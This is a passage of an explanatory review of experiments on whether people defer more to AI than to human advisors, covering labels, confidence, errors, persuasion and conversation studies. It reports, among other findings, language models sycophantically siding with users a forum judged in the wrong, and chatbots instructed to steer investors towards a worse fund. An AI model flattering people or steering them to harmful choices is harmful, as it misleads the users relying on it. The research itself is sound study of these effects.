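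Making both advisors 95 percent sure would remove confidence as a confound, but people already follow a very confident human almost completely, so they could hardly follow an AI more. A better experiment would have four groups, pairing each source with high and moderate confidence. It could measure the effect of labeling the advisor as AI or human at each level, and show whether confidence persuades people more when it comes from an AI.

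Two advisors may not seem equally sure even when they use identical wording. For *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments in which a total of 506 participants watched humans and AI systems make simple choices and judged how confident each one was. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that people thought the AI was more confident even when it behaved identically to the human. The difference was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions, and an additional experiment traced the difference to people's beliefs about what humans and AI could do.

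The label "AI" can therefore make advice seem more confident without any change in the advice. Researchers measuring the label's full effect should include this. To test whether people defer to AI for reasons other than apparent confidence, they need to ask participants how sure each advisor seemed, or state each advisor's confidence as a number so that participants have less to infer.

No published experiment seems to vary source and confidence independently and measure deference. Vodrahalli and colleagues came close in their slider experiments, where the position of the advice showed how sure the advisor was. For half of the advice, they moved that position by a fifth of the slider's width, towards the right answer or away from it. The advice's confidence was among the few factors that consistently affected people's responses, whether the advice was labelled as AI or human. But moving the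 advice changed its accuracy as well as its confidence, so the experiments did not separate the two effects.

### After people see an advisor's mistakes

The best-known evidence that people turn against algorithms comes from experiments in which participants first saw the algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three of them, people used business school applications to predict how well the applicants later did. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task that Logg and colleagues later borrowed.

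In four of the studies, participants saw the results of a statistical model, a human forecaster, both or neither before making the forecasts that would earn them money. In the remaining study, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus. The human was the participant themselves in most of the studies and an earlier participant in one.

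People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, while seeing the human's results did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the applicant task and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline task. Among people who saw both sets of results, 83 percent saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, those who did were still significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform.

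This was undertrust by either standard, because the model was accurate enough to justify choosing it and most people who saw both sets of results had direct evidence of that. But seeing the model's results did not always change people's choices much. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63 percent of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who had.

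Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. The human's mistakes were larger on average, which makes the greater loss of confidence in the algorithm more surprising. However, participants in the largest study estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right, and their estimates suggest a slightly different conclusion.

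| | Estimate without seeing any results | Estimate after seeing that forecaster's results | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| The participants themselves | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

After seeing results, people halved their estimates of how well the model and they themselves would do. The estimate for the model fell by more states because it started higher, and both estimates were still far too high. On this measure, people did not judge the model's errors by a harsher standard than their own.

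The study that used someone other than the participant as the human forecaster also weakens the contrast. It was the only one in which seeing the human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human. On a five-point scale, people who saw only the human's results rated their confidence in the human 0.32 points lower than people who saw neither set of results. Those who saw only the model's results rated their confidence in the model 0.44 points lower. People who saw the model perform were still less likely to choose it, but participants in the other studies probably stuck with the human forecaster partly because they had made the human forecasts themselves.

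### Bad advice from a person and from a program

Choosing a forecaster differs from using advice because the choice is all or nothing and people make it before seeing the forecasts it will apply to. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) measured how much people used forecasting advice from a person or from automation. Overall, people did not use the human's advice more, but after bad advice, their use of automated advice fell significantly more than their use of human advice. They also said they had much more in common with the human advisor, although they had no relationship with either.

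*Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation that includes this experiment and two later ones, also reports that people judged automated advisors more harshly after bad advice. The effect was stronger when the automated advisor had replaced a human one. Workplaces often introduce AI this way, but in most label experiments each participant uses only one of the two advisors.

Other studies have not found that errors turn people against algorithms. Logg and colleagues describe work by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than from a human, and still preferred the system after seeing it make mistakes. Experiments by Darrah and colleagues and crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues also found that people deferred more to an imperfect algorithm than to other people.

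Most of these results are compatible with deference falling more for algorithms than for humans after errors. They differ mainly on whether it falls enough that people then defer more to the human.

### Why experiments before and after an error can disagree

Suppose people start by giving an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's 0.30, and each visible mistake reduces the algorithm's weight by 0.10 and the person's by 0.03. After two mistakes each, the weights are almost equal, at 0.25 for the algorithm and 0.24 for the person. After three, they give the person's advice more weight, at 0.21 compared with 0.15. Researchers could therefore find algorithm appreciation, no difference or algorithm aversion in the same people, depending on how many mistakes those people had seen when deference was measured.

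Prahl notes that people usually use automated advice more than human advice at first, but that a few studies found initial mistrust of automation when they told participants nothing about either advisor's expertise. The common explanation for the later drop in use is that people expect automation to be almost perfect and humans to make mistakes, so a machine's error surprises them more.

A larger fall need not be unfair to the machine. Imagine that every advisor is either excellent, and right 95 percent of the time, or mediocre, and right 60 percent of the time. Someone thinks an AI has an 80 percent chance of being excellent and a human only a 20 percent chance. They then see each one make a single mistake. Excellent advisors are wrong 5 percent of the time and mediocre ones 40 percent, so the chance that the AI is excellent falls to:

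(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 33 percent

The same calculation for the human gives 3 percent. The accuracy this person should expect changes as follows.

| | Before the mistake | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 88% | 72% |
| Human | 67% | 61% |

The same mistake reduces the AI's expected accuracy by 16 points and the human's by 6, though the person applies the same rule to both. In this example, the AI's expected accuracy stays higher however many mistakes they make, if both have the same record. High expectations can therefore explain why deference to a program falls further after a mistake, as Prahl and Van Swol found, but not why people in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues often chose a human after seeing the model do better.

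People may make that choice because they expect humans to improve. Participants in those studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they are right, a human's past errors would be a weaker guide to future performance than a program's. But the human forecasts did not improve in the first study, where they were off by about 27 percentile points on average in both the practice and paid rounds.

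Perceived confidence could also contribute to people's loss of trust in a program after it makes a mistake. A mistake hurts a confident human's credibility more than a hesitant one's, and people think an AI is more confident than a human who behaves identically. People may therefore react to a program's error as they would to an overconfident colleague's, without being less tolerant of machines in particular. An experiment could test this by making a person and a program seem equally confident before each gives the same bad advice.

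A study of how errors change deference would also need a group that sees no errors. Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-rated experts accepted less of the AI's advice over the rounds, even though the advice was always good and nobody received feedback. Without such a group, a researcher could attribute a decline to bad advice when it would have happened anyway.

Whether people see an advisor's errors depends on the setting. A sales forecaster soon learns the actual sales, but someone who asks a chatbot about history or law may never find out that the answer was wrong. Experiments that give participants no feedback on accuracy are a better guide to situations like the chatbot example, where an advisor's confidence also has the most influence.

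## Experiments that separate the real source from the label

Experiments that give everyone the same advice under different labels measure the effect of the label, but not the effect of differences between what an AI and a person would recommend. A four-cell design measures both. Researchers collect advice from an AI and from people, then show each kind to some participants under its true label and to others under a false one.

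| | Label: AI | Label: human |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from an AI | A (true) | B (false) |
| Advice from people | C (false) | D (true) |

If the letters stand for the amount of deference in each cell, the comparisons estimate the following.

| Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A − B | Label effect for the AI's advice |
| C − D | Label effect for people's advice |
| A − C | Message effect when people think the source is an AI |
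| B − D | Message effect when people think the source is human |
| A − D | Label and message effects combined |

A study that only compares a real AI with a real person measures A − D. This gap equals the average of the two label effects plus the average of the two message effects. An experiment that varies the label and the message separately shows how much of the gap comes from each.

### Faces that look more sad or more happy

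Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested all four combinations of real source (human or AI) and label (human or AI). Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Each face blended a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so every set had a correct answer. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

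The first 50 participants judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, a bias of 3 points. Glickman and Sharot used those 5,000 answers to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network classified 65 percent of new sets as more sad, a bias of 15 points.

The network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. People were right only 63 percent of the time, so the faces were often a poor guide to what a person would answer. When the faces don't help, the network can best match people's answers by always picking the more common one. The researchers checked this by training the network on random answers, 53 percent of which were "more sad", and it then classified every set as more sad. When they trained it on almost entirely correct answers with the same 3-point bias, its own bias stayed at 3 points.

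People did not amplify the bias. Another 50 participants saw the first group's answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "more sad" 55 percent of the time, close to the first group's rate.

#### Switching answers and learning a bias

The main test had 200 new participants, 50 in each of four conditions. They judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with an advisor, which was either the network or the people who had seen the first group's answers. For each of these 300, participants answered, saw the advisor's answer and could then switch. Glickman and Sharot measured how often participants switched after a disagreement, and how much more often their first answers were "more sad" than when they had worked alone.

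| Advice from | Label | Switched after a disagreement | Increase in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The label affected switching more than the advice's real source did. The AI label raised the switching rate by 18.2 points, averaged over both kinds of advice. Advice that really came from the AI raised it by an average of 3.2 points compared with people's advice. The label therefore accounts for about 85 percent of the 21.5-point gap between the two truthfully labelled groups.

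The learned bias depended more on the advice than on the label. On average, the AI's advice added 3.5 points of bias and the AI label added 2.1, so the advice accounted for a little over 60 percent of the gap. The label's average effect on bias over the whole experiment was not statistically significant, but it grew with exposure. Participants who knew the answers came from the network gave "more sad" as their own first answer in 51 percent of their first 50 trials with it and 61 percent of their last 50. Among participants who thought the same answers came from a person, the rate rose from 51 to 55 percent.

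The two measures probably differ because people can only learn a bias that the advice contains. Participants who thought human answers came from an AI readily switched to them, but those answers were only slightly biased towards "more sad".

Participants also read that the human advice came from "another participant", but the researchers had combined answers from 50 people, which made the advice less consistent than one person's would be. Some of the message effect could therefore reflect this difference in consistency, as well as the difference in bias.

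#### Why the label effect is not yet overtrust in AI

The labels described unequal advisors. The AI was "an AI algorithm that was trained to perform the task", while the human was a participant who had already done it. A more skilled human, such as a psychologist trained to read faces, might have had as much influence as the algorithm, as is true of other comparisons with a peer. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that participants may have thought the AI was better at the task, which would make it reasonable to learn from it.

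The network was in fact slightly better, classifying 66 percent of sets correctly, but its bias made its "more happy" answers more reliable than its "more sad" ones. Suppose a participant is right 63 percent of the time, has no bias and makes errors independently of the network's. When the two disagree, the network has a 61 percent chance of being right if it answers "more happy" and a 49 percent chance if it answers "more sad". Judged by the network's actual accuracy, participants who switched in a third of disagreements were not deferring too much overall, though they gained nothing by switching to "more sad".

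The same paper reports two further experiments, both without a human advisor. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One of the algorithms they worked with gave estimates about 25 points too high, and people's own estimates, which they made before seeing the algorithm's, also became slightly too high. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. In the other, people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of which showed white men, and became more likely to pick a white man as the probable manager from a set of photographs. These results show that people can absorb a bias from AI output, but they might absorb as much from a biased colleague.

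### Persuasive messages under true and false labels

Persuasion studies often use only AI-written messages, which participants see under a true or a false label. This design measures the label's effect on responses to those messages, but not how the messages compare with ones written by people.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. An AI wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. Some participants read that the information came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some read that it came from a policy expert trained in U.S. policy, and some read nothing about its source. The two labelled sources are much better matched than the algorithm and the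 fellow participant in the faces experiment.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label is therefore unlikely to have made these messages much more persuasive, but it may have made them modestly less so. Older participants seemed to penalise the AI, as their support rose about 3 points less when they saw its label. Support was almost the same with the AI label as with no label.

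#### Flattering replies

A label also failed to protect people from flattery. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 801 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge who is in the wrong. In each case the forum had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply, labeled as coming from an AI or from another person, that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. GPT-4o also wrote the critical replies, using a forum user's arguments but keeping its own style, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

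Participants rated themselves about 1.5 points more in the right on a seven-point scale after supportive replies than after critical ones, and were about 1 point less willing to apologise or make amends. The label had no detectable effect on either result, and supportive replies had about the same influence under both labels. But when participants believed a person had written a reply, they rated its quality 0.6 points higher and its author's moral trustworthiness 1.1 points higher. Radiologists reading X-rays and people reading moral advice had also rated an AI lower without using its advice detectably less.

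The experiment included no replies written by people, but another part of the paper shows how their content might have differed. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. Someone who takes such a dispute to a chatbot is therefore more likely to be told they were right than someone who asks the forum. They may become more convinced of it through this message effect, even if the AI label has no effect. The difference between the models and people in general is probably smaller, because the researchers chose only posts on which the forum had sided against the writer.

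### Debates about conspiracy theories

Participants in these experiments read a fixed text, but Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the label in a conversation. Each of the 955 participants described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief in two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

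Confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. The researchers calculated that the data were about 518,000 times more likely under a statistical model that left out label and style than under one that included them. The larger model had six extra terms for label, style and their combinations, so this ratio is evidence against the six terms as a group and does not show how large an effect the label alone could have.

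Two similar studies suggest that labelling an AI as human can make it more persuasive. In one, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines debated a related conspiracy theory with the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Those who knew it was an AI lost an average of 7.1 points of confidence in the theory. Those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lost 5.9 points more. The final sample was 554 people, including a control group that discussed an unrelated topic.

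Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would be more persuasive, partly because people might worry less about losing face in front of a machine. Instead, participants found the supposed human less threatening and more neutral. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference, but participants rated it after the debate, so they may have judged the source neutral because it had persuaded them.

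In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans discussed a false or unsupported belief with ChatGPT. Some thought they were talking to ChatGPT, some to an expert on the topic, and some to another survey respondent who disagreed with them. Compared with the fellow-respondent label, the expert label reduced certainty in the belief significantly more, but the ChatGPT label did not.

These results may differ from those of Boissin and colleagues for several reasons. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on health questions, or may have become warier over time. Another possible reason is that Boissin and colleagues used the word "expert" without saying that the expert was human, whereas Ballot and colleagues gave their invented people backstories. If more people believed in the backstories than in the unnamed expert, the label would have had more chance to affect them.

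### When participants don't believe the label

When people don't believe a false label, its effect usually looks smaller than it is, because they respond to the source they think is real. In the study by Boissin and colleagues, 45 percent of the participants told they were talking to an expert later described their partner in terms that implied a human. Another 21 percent suspected an AI, and the other 34 percent wrote too little to tell.

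If believing the partner was human changed someone's confidence by an extra 3 points, and only that 45 percent believed it, the average difference between the groups would be 1.4 points. Boissin and colleagues still found no significant label effect when they excluded the people who suspected an AI, which makes disbelief a less likely explanation for the null result. But they could not exclude people who didn't mention their suspicions.

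Participants were much more likely to believe the labels in the policy study, perhaps because a short policy argument could plausibly come from either source. In that study, 95 percent of those shown the AI label believed it, compared with 89 percent of those shown the human label. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who didn't believe their label, the human label's advantage grew from 1.0 point to 1.8, still just short of statistical significance.

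Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human, and they acknowledge that this may have left the more gullible participants in the human-label group. The AI-label group had no equivalent exclusion.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the exclusions could have produced much of the human label's 5.9-point advantage. After the exclusions, the human-label group had about 182 people, whose confidence fell by about 13 points on average. If the 87 excluded people had responded like those who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would reduce the advantage to about 4 points. If their confidence had not changed at all, the advantage would be about 1.7 points. However, Ballot and colleagues found no significant differences in age, education or initial belief between the people they excluded and those they kept.

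People who leave an experiment early can cause a similar bias. In the study by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5 percent of participants in the expert-label group dropped out, compared with 42.7 percent in the AI-label group. The researchers still found no label effect when they assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

The main text of Glickman and Sharot's paper reports no check on whether participants believed the labels. Disbelief probably doesn't explain their main result, however, because a label nobody believed could not have nearly tripled the rate at which people switched to other people's answers. The advice in their study was also a single judgment, "more sad" or "more happy", which gives no clue to its source. A chatbot that produces several paragraphs of facts within seconds is much easier to recognise. To disguise theirs, Ballot and colleagues delayed the replies, added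 occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

Leaving out the label avoids a false statement, but people still guess who wrote the message. In the unlabelled group of the policy study, 39 percent thought a human had written it, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

### From persuasion to questions with correct answers

The label had a large effect when people judged faces and little or none when they read about policies or personal disputes. This may be because readers can assess the arguments in a persuasive message, whereas with an answer of "more sad" they can judge only the source. The experiments with guesses from photographs fit this explanation, since the advice was just a number and people gave it more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The chest X-ray experiments with wrong advice also fit, since doctors saw supporting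 findings and the label made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

The presence or absence of arguments does not fully explain when the label matters, because in the fracture experiments people accepted one- or two-word advice about equally often from an AI and from other participants. The faces experiment also compared a trained algorithm with a peer, while the policy study compared two experts, and that difference alone could have made the label effect smaller in the policy study. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give the same recommendation with and without reasons, and label the AI and the human as equally expert.

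Persuasion also needs a different benchmark. A 9.7-point change in support for paying student athletes cannot show whether readers trusted the message too much, because there is no agreed correct level of support. The conspiracy debates come closer to having correct answers, but in them the AI argued for the view that experts accept. Participants began about 85 percent sure of their conspiracy theories and ended about 75 percent sure. If the theories were false, most people deferred too little, and a label that made the AI more persuasive would have improved their accuracy.

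Misleading content is a better test of overtrust. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought an AI or a human had written it. Warning people in advance about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the misinformation afterwards did.

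Warning people that an AI is biased may reduce its influence more than labeling it as AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT and were less persuaded when they had been led to see it as politically biased. The label gives people little information about whether a particular answer is reliable, while a warning of bias gives them a reason to doubt it. Such a warning might reduce a human economist's influence just as much.

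## Live conversations with chatbots and with people

In everyday life, a chatbot and a colleague write their own answers and respond differently when someone objects. Experiments with live conversations are closer to this than experiments with a fixed text, but they mix any effect of labeling the advisor as AI or human with the effects of what the advisor says.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, and only the fourth had human advisors.

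### GPT-5 against other participants

Participants in the fourth experiment answered two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates (forwards). Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes per question, before answering again and learning the correct answer. The advisor was either the language model GPT-5 or another participant.

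The researchers gave every advisor an answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, "helpful" advisors always argued for the correct answer and "mixed" advisors did so half the time. Both kinds agreed with the participant's first answer in two of the four. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. The conversations covered questions that participants had felt sure about. Their average confidence was about 90 percent, but half of their answers were wrong.

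Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human advisor's answer 65 percent of the time. These figures are a poor measure of deference, and the disagreements are a better one, because in two of every five conversations the advisor was defending an answer the participant already held.

| Share who adopted the advisor's answer after a disagreement | GPT-5 | Human |
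|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 83% | 50% |
| Fifth conversation, after helpful advice | 90% | 51% |
| Fifth conversation, after mixed advice | 55% | 45% |
| Fifth conversation, advisor right | 78% | 65% |
| Fifth conversation, advisor wrong | 63% | 33% |

Across 263 final decisions, participants switched to GPT-5's answer in about 71 percent and to the human's in about 48 percent. They followed wrong advice from the AI at nearly twice the rate they followed wrong advice from the human. They also discriminated less between right and wrong advice when it came from the AI (15 points, compared with 32 for the human), though this difference in discrimination could be due to chance.

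On the last question, participants would have been right about half the time whether they always switched or never switched. The follow rates imply that they were right 57 percent of the time after talking to GPT-5 and 66 percent after talking to a person. That gap could also be due to chance, but there is no sign here that people gained from following the AI more often. They still had some reason to follow it more, particularly if they had just seen it get four questions right.

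### Why the gap is not a label effect

Participants saw the same neutral label for both kinds of advisor, so what they were told about the source can't explain the gap. But GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', with a median of 237 characters compared with 56. The researchers delayed GPT-5's messages to arrive at roughly human intervals, and both kinds of conversation had about the same number of messages. GPT-5 used calculations or mathematical reasoning in 59 percent of its conversations, compared with 13 percent for the human advisors.

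The human advisors were also a weak comparison. They were ordinary participants, and in 48 percent of conversations they had to argue against their own earlier answer. In an earlier test, students got only 47 percent of the original questions right, so many advisors probably had little idea why their assigned answer was correct. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. For example, one advisor supported the right answer to the balloon question by saying that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

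Human advisors gave up their assigned position in 6 percent of conversations, often in their first message, while GPT-5 never did. This lack of effort explains little of the gap in success rates, since leaving out people who conceded or never made their case raised the human rate by only 3 to 5 points on the first and last questions. To be a fair match for GPT-5, a human advisor would still need to know roughly as much about the questions.

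Even with the neutral label, 94 percent of those advised by GPT-5 said afterwards that their advisor was an AI, as did 53 percent of those advised by a person. This difference in beliefs could have contributed to the result.

Beliefs about whether the advisor was an AI are unlikely to explain most of the 22-point gap in final decisions. The share who thought they had an AI differed by 41 points between the two groups, so that belief would have to raise agreement by about 54 points to produce the whole gap. Among people with a human advisor, agreement differed by only 4 points depending on what they believed (51 versus 47 percent), with a margin of error of roughly 18 points. Only nine people with GPT-5 thought it was human, and they were, if anything, easier to persuade. But participants formed these beliefs during the conversations, and a human advisor who wrote unusually well may have seemed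 more like an AI. Randomly assigning true and false labels, as in the four-cell design, would avoid this problem.

### A good record helped only the AI

Compared with a mixed record, a helpful one raised agreement with GPT-5 by 35 points. For human advisors, the difference was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

This seems similar to the pattern in forecasting experiments, where people reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice after errors. Reliance on the AI also had more room to fall, because participants had sided with it in 83 percent of first disagreements. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour better than a person's does.

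They also suggest that human advisors may have lost the benefit of a good record by explaining correct answers badly. Participants noticed that the helpful human advisors were seldom wrong. They rated how often these advisors said incorrect things at 2.8 out of 7, close to the 2.4 they gave the helpful AI. Yet they rated their willingness to follow the human in a real situation at only 4.3, compared with 5.4 for the AI. If so, people responded to the quality of the explanations as well as to the record, which would be sensible. The experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts, because no human advisor had both a good record and good explanations.

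### Conversations, bare hints and missing feedback

The other three experiments used an earlier model, GPT-4.5, and had no human advisors. They tested how much deference to the AI depends on the conversation and on learning the correct answers afterwards. The table shows how often participants, all undergraduates, adopted the AI's answer to the final question, where the AI always disagreed with them.

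| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each question? | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3: hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3: hint | No | 19% | 16% |

In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the final question. In the third, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI was always wrong and every switch was a mistake. Conversations still changed 42 percent of these answers, compared with 17 percent for a one-line hint that gave the AI's answer without reasons.

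The AI label can't easily explain the advantage of conversation. Participants read that the hint came from an "experimental AI assistant", whereas the instructions for the conversations mentioned only an advisor. If the word "AI" made people defer, it should have made them more likely to follow the hint. However, the word "experimental" may have put some of them off.

It is also unclear whether the back-and-forth mattered or only the arguments, because no group read a full written argument without being able to reply. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compares AI with human persuaders and finds no significant difference between single messages and interactive conversations. But it had only eight comparisons that used single messages and four that used conversations, so it could easily have missed a difference.

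Conversation also let participants check the AI's arguments. In the earlier rounds of the third experiment, when participants did not see the correct answers, they accepted the AI's answer in 81 percent of disagreements when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent. Participants distinguished good advice from bad only when they could question it, but they were also much more likely to accept a wrong answer in conversation than with hints.

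#### Following an advisor that is always wrong

The 61 percent in the first experiment is fairly clear overtrust, given the evidence participants had. They had watched the AI get all four questions wrong, and on a two-option question the best use of such an advisor is to pick the other option. But the figure is less striking than it looks, because participants were only 21 percent confident in their own answers, and the researchers estimate that about 40 percent of participants that unsure would have switched by chance.

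In the second experiment, by contrast, where 89 percent followed the AI, nobody had told participants that it was wrong. They were again unsure of their own answers, so following it was reasonable given what they knew. It was still overtrust relative to the AI's record up to then. On the final question, the AI was right for about half of them.

Neither result shows that people overtrust AI in particular, because a human who was consistently wrong might have kept just as much influence. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, being wrong did not detectably reduce the influence of confident human advisors when participants got no feedback. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues can't resolve this question, because everyone in it saw the correct answers.

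### Expert debaters and a slower AI

Better human advisors reduce the gap but have not closed it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters helped choose the policy issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and earned bonuses for changing people's minds. Their conversation partners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

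The AI models still shifted opinions 6.0 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This training cut the AI's advantage to 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

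This is the most direct evidence that the message matters, because the AI and the topics stayed the same. The restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims were also more persuasive, even among the human groups alone.

People also rated the slower AI 7.5 points higher on how human it seemed, so part of the lost advantage could come from a change in what they believed about the source. But such beliefs would not explain why humans who made more claims were also more persuasive than other humans.

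### Steering people towards a worse fund

Policy questions have no agreed right answer. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by having people choose between two index funds, one of which was always worse for the amount they had decided to invest. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3 percent.

Ignoring growth, someone who pays in 50 units is better off with A, which leaves 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 units, than with B, which leaves 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. Someone who pays in 100 is better off with B, which leaves 91.2 units compared with 89.2 for A. Both funds track the same index, so growth doesn't change which is better. Only 64 percent of investors without an advisor chose the better fund.

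The researchers assigned each advisor at random to promote one fund. Some investors talked to a neutral "AI advisor" and others to one that their bank supposedly provided. A third group talked to another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. A smaller group of 200 investors talked to people who said they worked as financial advisors.

| Advisor | Followed advice to choose the better fund | Followed advice to choose the worse fund | Discrimination |
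|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 66% | 22 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Lay participant | 80% | 51% | 29 points |
| Financial advisor | 82% | 62% | 21 points |

The bank's chatbot is the fairest comparison with the human advisors because investors knew in both cases that someone might profit from their choice. Investors followed it more than they followed the lay advisors, by 10 points when the advice was right and 14 points when it was wrong. The professionals came much closer, at 6 points less effective than the two chatbots combined in promoting the better fund and 4 points less effective in promoting the worse one. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant.

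Investors trusted all of these advisors more than their accuracy justified, since the advice was right half the time, less often than investors were on their own. Investors with the neutral chatbot couldn't have known this. The others had a warning, although they didn't know which fund the advisor wanted them to choose.

The chatbots were labeled as AI, unlike the advisors in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, so part of the result could come from the label. The researchers also ran the groups on different days, and the groups differed somewhat in where people came from and what work they did. The chatbot's advantage over lay advisors was about the same after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

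#### What the transcripts showed

Greubel and colleagues compared the conversations to find out what made the chatbots more effective. Most investors sent only one message, whether their advisor was an AI or a human. The two kinds of advisor made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbots discussed fees in 91 percent of conversations and the humans in 81 percent. The chatbots also tended to write more, although their instructions limited each reply to three short sentences.

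Neither these differences nor standard measures of tone, readability and analytical language explained the gap in success. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it whether an AI or a person had written the messages. The AI advice averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advice 4.7. Controlling for these ratings reduced the AI's advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the analysis also included the language measures.

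This fits a message effect but is weak evidence for one. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice, and it may rate its own style more highly. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, but both models could be biased towards the same kind of prose. A persuasiveness rating also does not show which feature of the text persuaded people. The researchers say they cannot rule out an effect of the label.

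### Better ratings, same donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI made a much better impression than human partners but had no detectable effect on participants' decisions. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT first, some discussed it with another participant, and some made it without a conversation. The researchers truthfully told participants whom they would be talking to.

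| | ChatGPT | Human | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written by the advisor | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| How convincing the advice was (average rating) | 5.0 | 3.5 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

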